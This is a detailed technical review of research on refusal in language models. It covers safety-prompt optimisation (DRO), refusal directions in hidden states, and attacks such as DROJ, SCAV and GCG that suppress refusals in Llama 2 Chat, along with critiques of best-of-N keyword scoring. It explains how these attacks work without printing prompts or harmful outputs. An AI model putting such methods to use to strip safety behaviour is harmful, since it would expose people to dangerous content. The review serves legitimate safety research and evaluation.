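DRO reduced compliance on AdvBench from 10.3% to 1.4%. On a separate set of harmless queries, it cut refusals from 7.1% to 2.0%, which a uniform push towards refusal could not have done. Ordinary prompt tuning, which used the models' own good and bad replies as training data, did worse than DRO on both harmful sets and lowered the win rate.

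Removing the regulariser left the refusal results as good or slightly better, but the win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. For Mistral Instruct 0.1, it fell from 60% to 34%. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed these drops. They may also be relevant to the poor answers that embedding attacks produce.

Removing L_r had the opposite effect. Compliance on AdvBench went back up to 10.0%, almost the level of the original prompt, even though training still optimised the prompt for harmfulness recognition. The plots suggested that recognition alone doesn't produce refusal, and this result is stronger evidence for that. Removing L_h made little difference.

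The safety prompt also lowered answer quality, most of all for Llama 2 Chat. Its win rate was 66% with no prompt, 47% with the original safety prompt and 54% after DRO, so DRO recovered about a third of the loss. AlpacaEval used only 100 instructions, so each model's score has a margin of error of several points, but that alone can't explain a fall of 19 points. The claim that DRO preserves general performance is weaker for the other two safety prompts. After DRO, the average win rate fell from 63.0% to 61.8% with Mistral's prompt and from 62.6% to 59.6% with the shortened one.

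The choice of training queries also affected quality. When the researchers replaced their harmful questions with AdvBench instructions, DRO still reduced compliance, but the win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. The researchers suspected that the method had partly captured a difference in format, because the harmful queries were now commands while the harmless ones were still questions.

They also tested DRO against GCG suffixes. Compliance was 54.1% with no safety prompt, 13.3% with the original one and 3.1% with DRO. The suffixes were optimised against Llama 2 Chat without the DRO prompt, so the test doesn't show how well DRO would work against suffixes optimised with that prompt in place.

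Zheng and colleagues warned that someone could misuse the method by reversing the labels in L_r, which would reward lower refusal probabilities for harmful queries. They expected this to damage the model's general abilities, because the optimiser would work against a distinction the model already makes, and they thought the damage would hinder misuse. They reported no experiment testing this. An attack derived from DRO followed in November 2024.

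### From one refusal direction to several

DRO influences hidden states only through the input. In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues changed them directly (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction without fitting to refusal rates. Erasing this direction from the hidden states made models answer requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. A single direction had this effect in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights.

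*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replicated the basic result. Erasing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and did not change refusals of harmless ones. The direction is also useful for defence. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) uses the size of a hidden state's component along it as a harmfulness score, and sets the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

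In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradient descent to search for other refusal directions. A direction qualified if adding more of it steadily raised the probability of refusal, and if erasing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing the replies to harmless ones. They found whole regions of such directions, which they called concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular basis vectors in which no weight is negative. If the basis vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone would include (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8).

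The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Higher-dimensional cones were less reliable because more of the directions sampled from them had only a weak effect on refusal. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, since each layer mixes the information it receives. They therefore used a stricter test, in which erasing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged in every layer. Several directions that affected refusal passed this test. In a small Gemma model, erasing several together suppressed refusal more than erasing one, which supports the view that they belong to separate mechanisms. GCG suffixes could also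 weaken one of these independent directions, so an attacker can affect it through the input. A defence that monitors only one direction might miss such an attack.

It remains uncertain how distinct these mechanisms are. The researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, and they had produced the harmful targets and the refusals by manipulating the single direction from the earlier work. In November 2025, *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues) described refusal using several closely related directions, where earlier work had looked for perpendicular ones.

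Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offered a way to reconcile the two pictures. They computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, vague questions and tasks the model cannot perform. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. On Gemma, it raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% for harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether it mentioned the law or a failure to understand the request.

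Scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths. Erasing directions had less uniform effects. With the safety direction erased, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues concluded that different refusals share a common core but also have parts of their own, though they tested only three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

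### Recognising harm and refusing it

Safety-trained models usually refuse what they recognise as harmful, so a difference between averages for harmful and harmless prompts could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. Researchers have not always distinguished between them. Wollschläger and colleagues summarise the DRO paper as showing a shift along a harmfulness direction, although in that paper Zheng and colleagues argued that safety prompts shift queries towards refusal without improving the recognition of harm.

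*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing hidden states at different positions in the input. Hidden states clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's request, and by whether the model would refuse at the chat template's markers after it. The researchers then built a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects on the reply, and found that they did.

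This supports the explanation that Zheng and colleagues preferred, but it also shows a gap in their test. They measured hidden states only at the last input token, which comes after the request, so they might have missed an improvement in recognition that a safety prompt produced at the request itself.

The relationship between the two directions also varies across layers and models. *HARC* (2026) found that their cosine similarity in Llama 3.1 8B changes from layer to layer and that they separate in certain layers. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a weak harmfulness signal in the middle layers and a much larger change towards refusal in the late layers. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

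Jailbreaks could therefore work by weakening either signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) studied text jailbreaks on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model and found that successful ones substantially weakened the harmfulness signal, some much more than others. A model can also give a harmful answer when the signal is still present. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary the amount of computation per token, found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous in an intermediate layer but still received a harmful answer.

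## November 2024: the same method turned against refusal

Ten months after DRO appeared, Hu and Wang (2024), two researchers at Brown University, rebuilt it as an attack called Directed Representation Optimization Jailbreak (DROJ). They kept most of the original design. They estimated the refusal direction in the same way, optimised a soft prompt in front of the query and reused the same 200 training queries.

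DRO uses labels to move harmful queries towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. DROJ, however, removes the labels and moves every query away from refusal.

This is an easier task, because the same shift can serve for every query. The shift is roughly the reverse of what an ordinary safety prompt does. DROJ also differs slightly from the misuse that Zheng and colleagues had warned about, because it doesn't distinguish between harmful and harmless queries. Their reason for expecting reversed labels to damage a model therefore doesn't apply directly, but the answers were still poor.

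### A loss that never levels off

Let z be the change in a query's refusal score, f(x_θ) − f(x₀), where x₀ is the hidden state for the plain query and x_θ is the hidden state once the soft prompt is in front of it. A negative z means that the model has become less likely to refuse. For N training inputs, the main loss is

L_a = (1/N) × [log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) + … + log σ(z_N)]

The logistic function σ always gives a number between 0 and 1, so every logarithm is negative, and the optimiser minimises their average. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). As z falls, σ(z) approaches 0 and the slope approaches 1, so once z is well below zero, moving a query one point further from refusal lowers its logarithm by about 1.

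DRO also moves some queries (the harmless ones) away from refusal, but it uses a different loss, −log(1 − σ(z)). This loss can't fall below zero, and its slope, σ(z), shrinks as the query moves away from refusal.

| Change in refusal score (z) | DROJ loss | DROJ slope | DRO loss, harmless query | DRO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
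| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −10 | −10.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A query with a refusal score of 2.5 has a predicted refusal probability of 0.92. Lowering the score by 5 points reduces the probability to 0.08, and lowering it by 10 reduces it to below 0.001. Another 10 points would make no practical difference, but DROJ's loss decreases as much over those points as over the first 10, while DRO's loss barely decreases after the first 5.

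The top row of the table also shows that when a query has moved the wrong way, towards refusal, DRO's loss has a large gradient to correct it, while DROJ's has a very small one. Hu and Wang argue that minimising their loss is equivalent to minimising the shift itself, because the logarithm and σ both rise with z. That holds for a single query but not for an average. Suppose one soft prompt changes two refusal scores by −4 each, and another changes them by −10 and +2. The average change is −4 for both prompts, but the average losses are −4.02 and −5.06, so optimisation would favour the second prompt, even though it makes one of the queries more likely to be refused. Hu and Wang's plots show both kinds of query moving away from refusal, so this flaw seems to have done little harm in practice.

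DROJ keeps DRO's regulariser, which penalises changes in the dimensions that the refusal predictor ignores. Hu and Wang included it because changing a hidden state directly can change the query's meaning, so the model might answer a different question. Both papers give the penalty the same weight, but it probably restrains DROJ less. DRO's pull along the refusal direction fades once a query has moved far enough, so the penalty can then reverse unnecessary changes in other dimensions, whereas DROJ's pull stays close to full strength throughout. The penalty also doesn't limit movement along the refusal direction itself.

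DROJ drops DRO's other term, which was meant to preserve the model's recognition of harm. Removing that term made little difference to DRO, so its absence probably doesn't explain much of DROJ's results.

DROJ's loss does not reward answering the question. It also doesn't specify any words of the reply, whereas an attack with a target opening specifies the first ones. Two hidden states with the same refusal score and penalty therefore get the same loss, even if one leads to a clear answer and the other to a repetition of the question.

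### Results on Llama 2 Chat

Hu and Wang tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which had refused harmful queries more often than any other model in the DRO study. They gave it all 520 AdvBench requests and the 100 MaliciousInstruct questions without a safety prompt, and scored its responses by keyword.

The attack success rate was 100% on both sets, compared with 5% on AdvBench without an attack. Hu and Wang list 45.4% for GCG and 60.8% for the attack from *AutoDAN* (2023), which evolves readable jailbreak prompts by recombining and rewriting their sentences.

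The soft prompt had not been fitted to any of the test requests, and AdvBench consists of commands, while the training queries were all "How to" questions. The result is therefore good evidence that, at least in this model, one sequence of vectors can suppress the usual refusal phrases across many topics and phrasings.

The vectors are unreadable. Hu and Wang looked up the nearest vocabulary token to each one and got a jumble of word fragments in several languages. DRO's optimised prompts mostly still matched their original text, but DRO started from a written safety prompt, while DROJ started from random vectors.

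When Hu and Wang read the replies, they found that the model often gave no real information and frequently just repeated the question. Keyword scoring counts such replies as successes. The paper doesn't report how many there were, so readers can't tell how many of the 520 requests the model answered. To address the uninformative replies, Hu and Wang added a helpfulness prompt.

### Twenty-five chances per request

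Hu and Wang sampled 25 replies to each request and scored the most harmful one. Keyword scoring doesn't rank replies by harm, so in effect a request presumably counted as a success if any of the 25 contained no refusal phrase. If p is the chance that a single reply succeeds, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^25

If p is 12%, all 25 replies fail about 4% of the time (0.88^25), so the request succeeds about 96% of the time. An attack can therefore have a near-perfect success rate even when about seven in eight replies fail.

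DROJ must have done better than that, since a 12% chance per reply would leave about 21 of the 520 AdvBench requests without a success. But it may not have done much better. If the chance were the same for every request, 23% would give even odds of at least one success on each of the 520.

A best-of-25 figure also does not determine the average success rate per reply. Suppose 20% of replies succeed overall. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the best-of-25 rate is also 20%. If every request has a 20% chance of success each time, the best-of-25 rate is 99.6%.

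In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They sampled replies to the MaliciousInstruct questions without any jailbreak prompt and varied how randomly the model chose its words. The average success rate per reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

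Their 20% figure shows why comparing studies requires caution. Zheng and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 2 Chat complied with only 1% of the same questions, even with 20 tries at each. The two studies also used different classifiers.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found an unequal comparison in the study that introduced MaliciousInstruct. Its researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG, but they took the best of 392 replies for their attack and only one reply for GCG. With 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would reach a success rate of 98%.

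In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the 7-billion-weight model, took the best of 50 highly random replies to each, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on those requests, with a different judge. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because some of the requests were harmless questions about subjects such as dating apps. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-many success rate show that the attack beats sampling the plain request the same number of times.

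Hu and Wang did include that comparison. The unattacked model also had 25 tries at each AdvBench request and succeeded on 5% of the requests, or about 0.2% of replies if every request had the same chance. Repeated sampling alone therefore can't account for the 100%. The soft prompt clearly had a large effect on refusal phrases, but its success rate for a single reply is unknown.

### Borrowed baselines and impossible numbers

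The comparison with other attacks is weaker because Hu and Wang did not run GCG or AutoDAN themselves. They copied both figures from the AutoDAN paper, citing a lack of time and resources, and planned to run the attacks later for a fairer comparison.

The gap between 100% and 60.8% shows little about which method is better, because the test conditions differed in ways that favour each side. GCG and AutoDAN had to find real text and had no stated allowance of 25 replies per request, but they could fit a new prompt to every AdvBench request. DROJ used one soft prompt for all of them and had never been optimised on AdvBench. In the AutoDAN paper, reusing each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list cut success on Llama 2 Chat to 28.1% for AutoDAN and 12.9% for GCG. That test is closer to DROJ's, but the difference in sampling remains.

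*AutoDAN* also reports a second score, based on a language model's judgment of whether the response essentially answers the request. This score is 65.6% for AutoDAN and 43.1% for GCG. AutoDAN scores higher than it does under keyword scoring, perhaps because some replies answered the request but added a warning that matched a refusal phrase. Hu and Wang copied only the keyword figures and reported no comparable second score for DROJ, which would have shown how much the repeated questions mattered.

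Two numbers in the DROJ paper can't be right as printed. The first is the final value of the main loss, 14.74. The printed formula averages logarithms of numbers below 1, so its result must be negative. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. In that case, the average change in refusal score was about −14.7, because log σ(z) is almost equal to z when z is that low. For a query that began with a refusal probability of 0.92, such a change would reduce the predicted probability to about five in a million. This would fit a loss that keeps lowering the refusal score long after refusal has become improbable, but the estimate depends on a guess about the misprint.

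The second is the success rate on MaliciousInstruct without an attack, which Hu and Wang give as 0.0001. The set has 100 questions, so the smallest possible rate above zero is 0.01. Even if individual replies were counted, one success among 2,500 would be 0.0004. Hu and Wang may have converted 1% to a decimal twice, since Zheng and colleagues found a rate of 1% for this model and these questions. The true rate must be close to zero, so the error hardly affects the comparison with 100%.

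The formula for fitting the refusal predictor has a smaller error. It takes the logarithm of a score that can be negative, and seems to be missing the step that turns the score into a probability. These errors don't show that the experiment failed, but they make it harder to check the paper against its numbers.

Hu and Wang also tested only one model, and they state that the soft prompt does not transfer to others. Three of the four versions of each training query included a safety prompt, but they tested DROJ without one, so the 100% result doesn't show whether it could overcome a safety prompt. Hu and Wang add that anyone who can run this attack could also get harmful answers from the Llama 2 base model, as Qi and colleagues had done.

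### Attacks that also measured quality

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, had already tried to balance attack success against answer quality. They designed their attack, SCAV, to change the model's internal state as little as possible, because larger changes tended to make replies repetitive or irrelevant. They call its main version an embedding-level attack, but it alters hidden states inside the layers rather than the input embeddings. A second version searches for text prompts.

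The tests used 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. GPT-4 supplemented the keyword scoring by judging whether each reply was relevant, whether it was useful, and whether it had language flaws such as repetition. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, with AdvBench first and StrongREJECT second.

| Attack | Keyword success | Relevant answer | Useful answer | Language flaws |
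|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAV, hidden states | 100 / 100 | 96 / 98 | 92 / 96 | 2 / 10 |
| Soft prompt | 56 / 64 | 50 / 44 | 40 / 38 | 62 / 66 |
| SCAV, text prompt | 54 / 60 | 60 / 46 | 44 / 40 | 52 / 44 |
| GCG | 28 / 26 | 32 / 26 | 10 / 16 | 76 / 72 |

SCAV's hidden-state attack matched DROJ's perfect keyword score, and most of its answers were also useful. An attack can therefore remove refusals without making the answers useless. Human reviewers largely agreed with GPT-4, although they found language flaws in 12% of SCAV's AdvBench replies, compared with 2% for GPT-4.

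The soft-prompt row uses the method of Schwinn and colleagues, which succeeded less often here than they had reported for the same model. Xu and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own attack, so they had less reason to get the best results from it. Even so, the flaws in more than 60% of replies are consistent with the repetition that Schwinn and colleagues noticed in 2023.

SCAV's text prompts were also designed to preserve answer quality, but about half of the replies to them still had language flaws. That aim alone therefore doesn't explain the good results of the embedding-level attack, which controls the model's internal state more directly.

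Keyword scoring also overstated the hidden-state attack's success, though by less. Across seven open models, the average keyword success rate was 99.1%, while 87% of answers were useful and 12% had flaws. On AdvBench, the attack's keyword success rate against Qwen 1.5 was 100%, but the model gave useful answers to only 66% of requests. SCAV also reached a keyword success rate of 97.3% and an average harmfulness score of 4.72 out of 5 on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget harmful knowledge.

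In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (July 2026), Cakar, Guan and Kehe found a much wider gap. They optimised text suffixes to suppress the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified, to find out whether refusal depends on one place in the network or on many. They compared suffixes that targeted a single layer and position with suffixes that targeted every layer and position, and scored Llama 2 Chat's replies in three ways. The table gives success rates in percent.

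| Condition | Keyword scoring | LlamaGuard | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG suffix | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix targeting one layer and position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Suffix targeting all layers and positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal direction erased inside the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The first row shows results without an attack, yet keyword scoring counts 39% of requests as successes. The classifiers found no harmful replies in that row, so the list of phrases must have missed many refusals or counted harmless replies as successes.

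Cakar and colleagues describe the 91% for their broadest suffix as approaching the 98% for erasing the direction. Under the HarmBench judge, the figures are 1% and 62%, so the suffix achieved hardly any of what erasing the direction did. The ranking of the suffixes is also uncertain. The broad suffix did better than the narrow one under keyword scoring and LlamaGuard but worse under the HarmBench judge, and the gap between them is only a few points under either classifier. The ranking is therefore weak support for the researchers' view that refusal is spread across the network. They also offer another explanation, that the broader objective gave the optimiser more information.

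The study had limited computing power, so longer optimisation might have produced more harmful replies. A separate experiment tested another suffix method on the Gemma 3 family, using only keyword scoring. The method scored 34% on the 4-billion-weight model and 0% on the 12-billion-weight model. It scored 100% on the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, matching DROJ and SCAV on Llama 2 Chat, but Cakar and colleagues note that this model had become incoherent.

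## Why the answers repeat or say little, and what a helpfulness prompt restores

When Hu and Wang attacked Llama 2 Chat, it often repeated the question instead of answering it. There are at least four possible reasons. The loss only rewards the absence of a refusal. The optimiser may fit the input so closely to a few target words that the rest of the reply suffers. The shift in hidden states may destroy information about the question. Or the model may start repeating for some minor reason and then get stuck, because each repetition makes the next one more likely.

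More than one of these explanations can be true, and neither Hu and Wang nor Schwinn and colleagues ran an experiment to tell them apart. Other measurements still rule out some versions of each.

### Rewarding only the absence of a refusal

Neither DROJ's loss nor the loss of a target-opening attack penalises empty answers, so minimising either one does not rule out vectors that produce them.

The lack of a reward for usefulness does not by itself spoil the answers. The hidden-state attack by Xu and colleagues had no such reward, yet more than 90% of its answers from Llama 2 Chat were useful. Erasing the refusal direction involves no loss function, and Cakar and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge classified 62% of the resulting replies as real attempts at the task.

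A loss that covers the whole reply doesn't guarantee good answers either. Zheng and colleagues compared DRO with ordinary prompt tuning, using the same 200 queries and the same initial safety prompt for both. Prompt tuning's loss covers every word of an example reply, while DRO's loss doesn't involve the reply. On Llama 2 Chat, prompt tuning lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 47% to 37%, and DRO raised it to 54%. The averages over eight models moved in the same directions. The researchers attribute this to prompt tuning's use of examples from only one narrow task.

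The missing reward therefore explains why nothing stopped the answers from getting worse. Something else must have made them worse.

### Overfitting to a few words

The best evidence for overfitting is the test by Schwinn and colleagues on the model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Without an attack, it answered 3.6% of the 55 questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. With universal soft prompts, it gave at least one correct answer to 25.5% of the questions at the shortest prompt length and 16.4% at the longest. With individual soft prompts, it did so for 20% and 14.5%. Universal soft prompts did better at every length, as one would expect if a prompt that has to suit many questions has less room to overfit.

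These percentages are based on few questions. Correct answers fell from 14 to 9 with universal soft prompts and from 11 to 8 with individual ones. The pattern also did not appear in a second test on TOFU, a collection of invented facts that researchers use to test forgetting. There, Schwinn and colleagues scored the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised the score from below 0.3 to about 0.5, and the length of the soft prompt made no considerable difference.

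*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* reports larger effects, such as the fall in attack success from 72% to 18% during a long optimisation with the longest input. The starting point made little difference, since success also fell from 67% to 27% when the input began as real tokens and from 65% to 30% when half of it did. The damage therefore seems to come from the optimisation, not from starting with vectors that match no words.

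However, repetition was only one way to fail that paper's test, and the success rates don't show how many of the failures were repetitions. The researchers also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and produces loops even in unattacked models. Some of the repetition they attributed to overfitting could have come from the decoding.

DROJ has no target words to overfit, but it could overfit its refusal predictor. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which proposes a different way to optimise soft prompts, points out that the quality of this predictor limits how good DRO's training signal can be. DROJ inherits that limit, which matters more here because DROJ's loss never levels off. The predictor was fitted to the hidden states of ordinary queries, with and without ordinary safety prompts. It can assign a very low refusal score to a hidden state far outside that range,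 but nobody checked whether a model in such a state complies with the request or just writes something that isn't a refusal. The attack worked on new requests, so the predictor's direction was right at least for avoiding refusal phrases.

### Losing the question

Three findings count against the strongest form of the idea that the shift destroys information, which is that the user's question is lost. Attacked models can repeat the question, which they couldn't do if its words were lost. They also gave correct answers to specific questions in the Harry Potter results. Finally, *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* reports that altering a request's own embeddings need not change its meaning.

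A weaker form is more plausible. The model may still represent the question's words but no longer represent the kind of answer they call for, such as a list of steps or an explanation. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) proposes that a model falls back on repeating earlier text when it can't find a plausible continuation, because that text already fits the context. An attack might make both the usual refusal and the usual answer unlikely, leaving the question as the nearest text to copy. This would explain why DROJ's replies repeat the question. However, the paper studied uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, and nobody has tested the idea on jailbroken models.

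DRO's regulariser was meant to prevent this kind of information loss, and removing it lowered the average win rate by about eleven points. But on Llama 2 Chat, the only model that Hu and Wang attacked, the win rate fell by just one point, from 54% to 53%. This result only weakly supports the idea that lost information caused DROJ's poor answers. However, DROJ started from random vectors rather than a written prompt, so it may have changed much more of the hidden state than DRO did.

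Hu and Wang report only one figure that could show how much the protected part of the hidden state changed, a final penalty of 1.99. This means that the numbers in that part typically moved by about 1.4 (the square root of 1.99). Hu and Wang don't report how large those numbers normally are, so the change could be slight or drastic.

The regulariser also protects less than it seems to. It directly constrains only the top layer's hidden state at the last input token, which the model uses only to pick the first token of the reply. For later tokens, attention uses what the lower layers computed at every earlier position, not the top layer's output. The soft prompt affects all of these hidden states, so the penalty restrains them indirectly, but an optimiser could keep the penalised vector almost unchanged while disturbing the ones that the rest of the reply depends on. *The Safety Operator*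 makes the related criticism that measuring at the end of the input treats everything before the query as a single block.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, found that as they increased the perturbation of the embeddings, replies went from refusal to compliance, and then to text that had lost the meaning of the question. On that evidence, a loss that keeps changing the embeddings after the model has stopped refusing could move them past the point where the model gives useful answers.

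### How repetition sustains itself

Language models can fall into loops without an embedding attack. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages from web pages. With greedy decoding, 74% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. They also found that the probability of a phrase kept rising with each repetition, for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones.

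*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) explains how a model comes to repeat a sentence. The model first generates a sentence that it assigns a high probability. Because it uses the earlier text to predict what comes next, that sentence becomes more likely to appear again. After several repetitions, the probability is so high that the model can't stop repeating it.

Researchers have since looked for the parts of the network that cause repetition. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons in the middle layers that detect repeated patterns and neurons in higher layers that strengthen copying. These neurons often depend on induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that in models trained to reason at length, attention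 concentrates on the very first and most recent tokens. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, the model attends to them even more and assigns a higher probability to repeating them. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes a repetitive state that sustains itself and is hard to escape.

Why models have this tendency is less clear. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on repetition in the training text from those based on copying circuits in the trained network. The best evidence for the role of training text comes from *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023), which found that models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more, and that blocking attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced the problem. Such experiments require training new models, so they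 cover only a few. Under either explanation, the tendency exists before an attack, and a soft prompt would only have to trigger it.

Hu and Wang used nucleus sampling rather than greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues had introduced this method partly to avoid loops. It draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, which Hu and Wang set to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.95, only 0.36% of GPT-2's continuations ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human texts.

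Chen and Wang showed in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (October 2026) that nucleus sampling can nevertheless make a loop inescapable once it starts. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, it reaches the threshold by itself, so the sampler can't choose any other token.

If a model is in a loop of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, sampling from all tokens repeats the loop once more with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, and five more times with a probability of about 0.5%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 leaves only the looping token to choose at each step, so the model repeats the loop until something stops the output.

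Chen and Wang tested this on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They wrote a sentence into the text up to 200 times and measured the probability of every token in the next copy. With a threshold of 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, while none were without a threshold. It took between 5 and 71 repetitions for half of the sentences to lock.

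Removing the threshold doesn't always help in practice, because a loop with a tiny chance of ending can still continue until the output reaches its length limit. At a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 53 of 360 outputs without a threshold and in 59 with its usual settings. These prompts asked for structured text such as tables and lists. Loops were much rarer in ordinary prose at the usual settings, occurring in none of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

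Self-reinforcement can therefore explain why an attacked model stays in a loop, but these results don't show what starts the loop. If prose rarely loops under nucleus sampling, frequent repetition after an attack suggests that the soft prompt triggers it. This is still an inference, because Llama 2 Chat wasn't among the models tested, and Hu and Wang had no comparison without an attack, since the model then gave short refusals instead of long answers. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) also argues that different mechanisms sustain repetition, so loops that a researcher writes into the text may not behave like those that follow an attack.

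The same copying tendency could also contribute to replies that repeat the question once, although these aren't loops either. The question already appears once in the prompt, so the model can copy it from there.

An evaluator could test this on harmless questions by using the same soft prompt with and without a threshold that lets the sampler leave a loop. If the threshold makes the answers sensible, self-reinforcement caused most of the problem. If the answers become varied but still have no content, the problem began before the loop.

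### Why low perplexity does not mean good text

Schwinn and colleagues excluded the request, the soft prompt and the target opening from their perplexity calculation. The surprising drop in perplexity under attack therefore can't be due to the opening, which the attack made more likely, but it could be due to answers that repeat themselves in a loop.

For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

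perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ])

Perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Its lowest possible value is 1, when every token has a probability of 1. A loop gets close to this because each repetition raises the probability of the next. In the models that Chen and Wang tested, a typical token had a probability above 0.99 after 200 repetitions.

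Good writing isn't that predictable, since readers usually can't guess the words that tell them something. Holtzman and colleagues found the following values for GPT-2 Large. The last column gives the percentage of passages that ended in a repeated phrase.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94 |
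| Nucleus sampling (0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22 |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at each step and picks the most probable one at the end. It has almost the same perplexity as greedy decoding but far fewer loops, so perplexity doesn't measure how repetitive a text is. Sampling from all tokens (last row) almost never loops, but it often produces incoherent text, and its perplexity is well above that of human writing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argued that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text rather than the lowest possible.

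A loop could produce the drop in perplexity that Schwinn and colleagues observed. Suppose a reply of 100 tokens is informative throughout, and each token has a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is 10. Now suppose the model writes only the first 20 of these tokens and then falls into a loop, where each token has a probability of 0.9. The perplexity falls to about 1.7, although the last 80 tokens add no information.

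The drop was largest for Mistral, the base release, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report how often any model repeated itself, so it's unclear whether loops caused the drop. Their filter for likely successes, which selects answers with low perplexity and high toxicity, would also let some loops through, such as a repeated insult. Counting repeated phrases would catch many loops but miss fluent, varied answers that contain no useful information.

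### What the helpfulness prompt changed

Hu and Wang suspected that their soft prompt overemphasized agreeing and distracted the model from the question. They describe the helpfulness prompt as a shortened version of the Llama 2 system prompt without its safety instructions.

With this prompt, success fell from 100% to 98.46% (512 of 520 requests) on AdvBench and stayed at 100% on MaliciousInstruct. These are again best-of-25 keyword scores.

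Such a score can hide a large change in individual replies. A success rate of only about 15% per reply would produce the 98.46% if the rate were the same for every request. The real rate was probably higher and varied between requests, but the published figures don't show whether the helpfulness prompt made refusals slightly or much more common.

Keyword scoring might have miscounted the eight failures as refusals. If the helpfulness prompt turned some empty replies into real answers with warnings, some of those warnings could contain a listed refusal phrase, and the measured success rate would fall even though the answers had improved.

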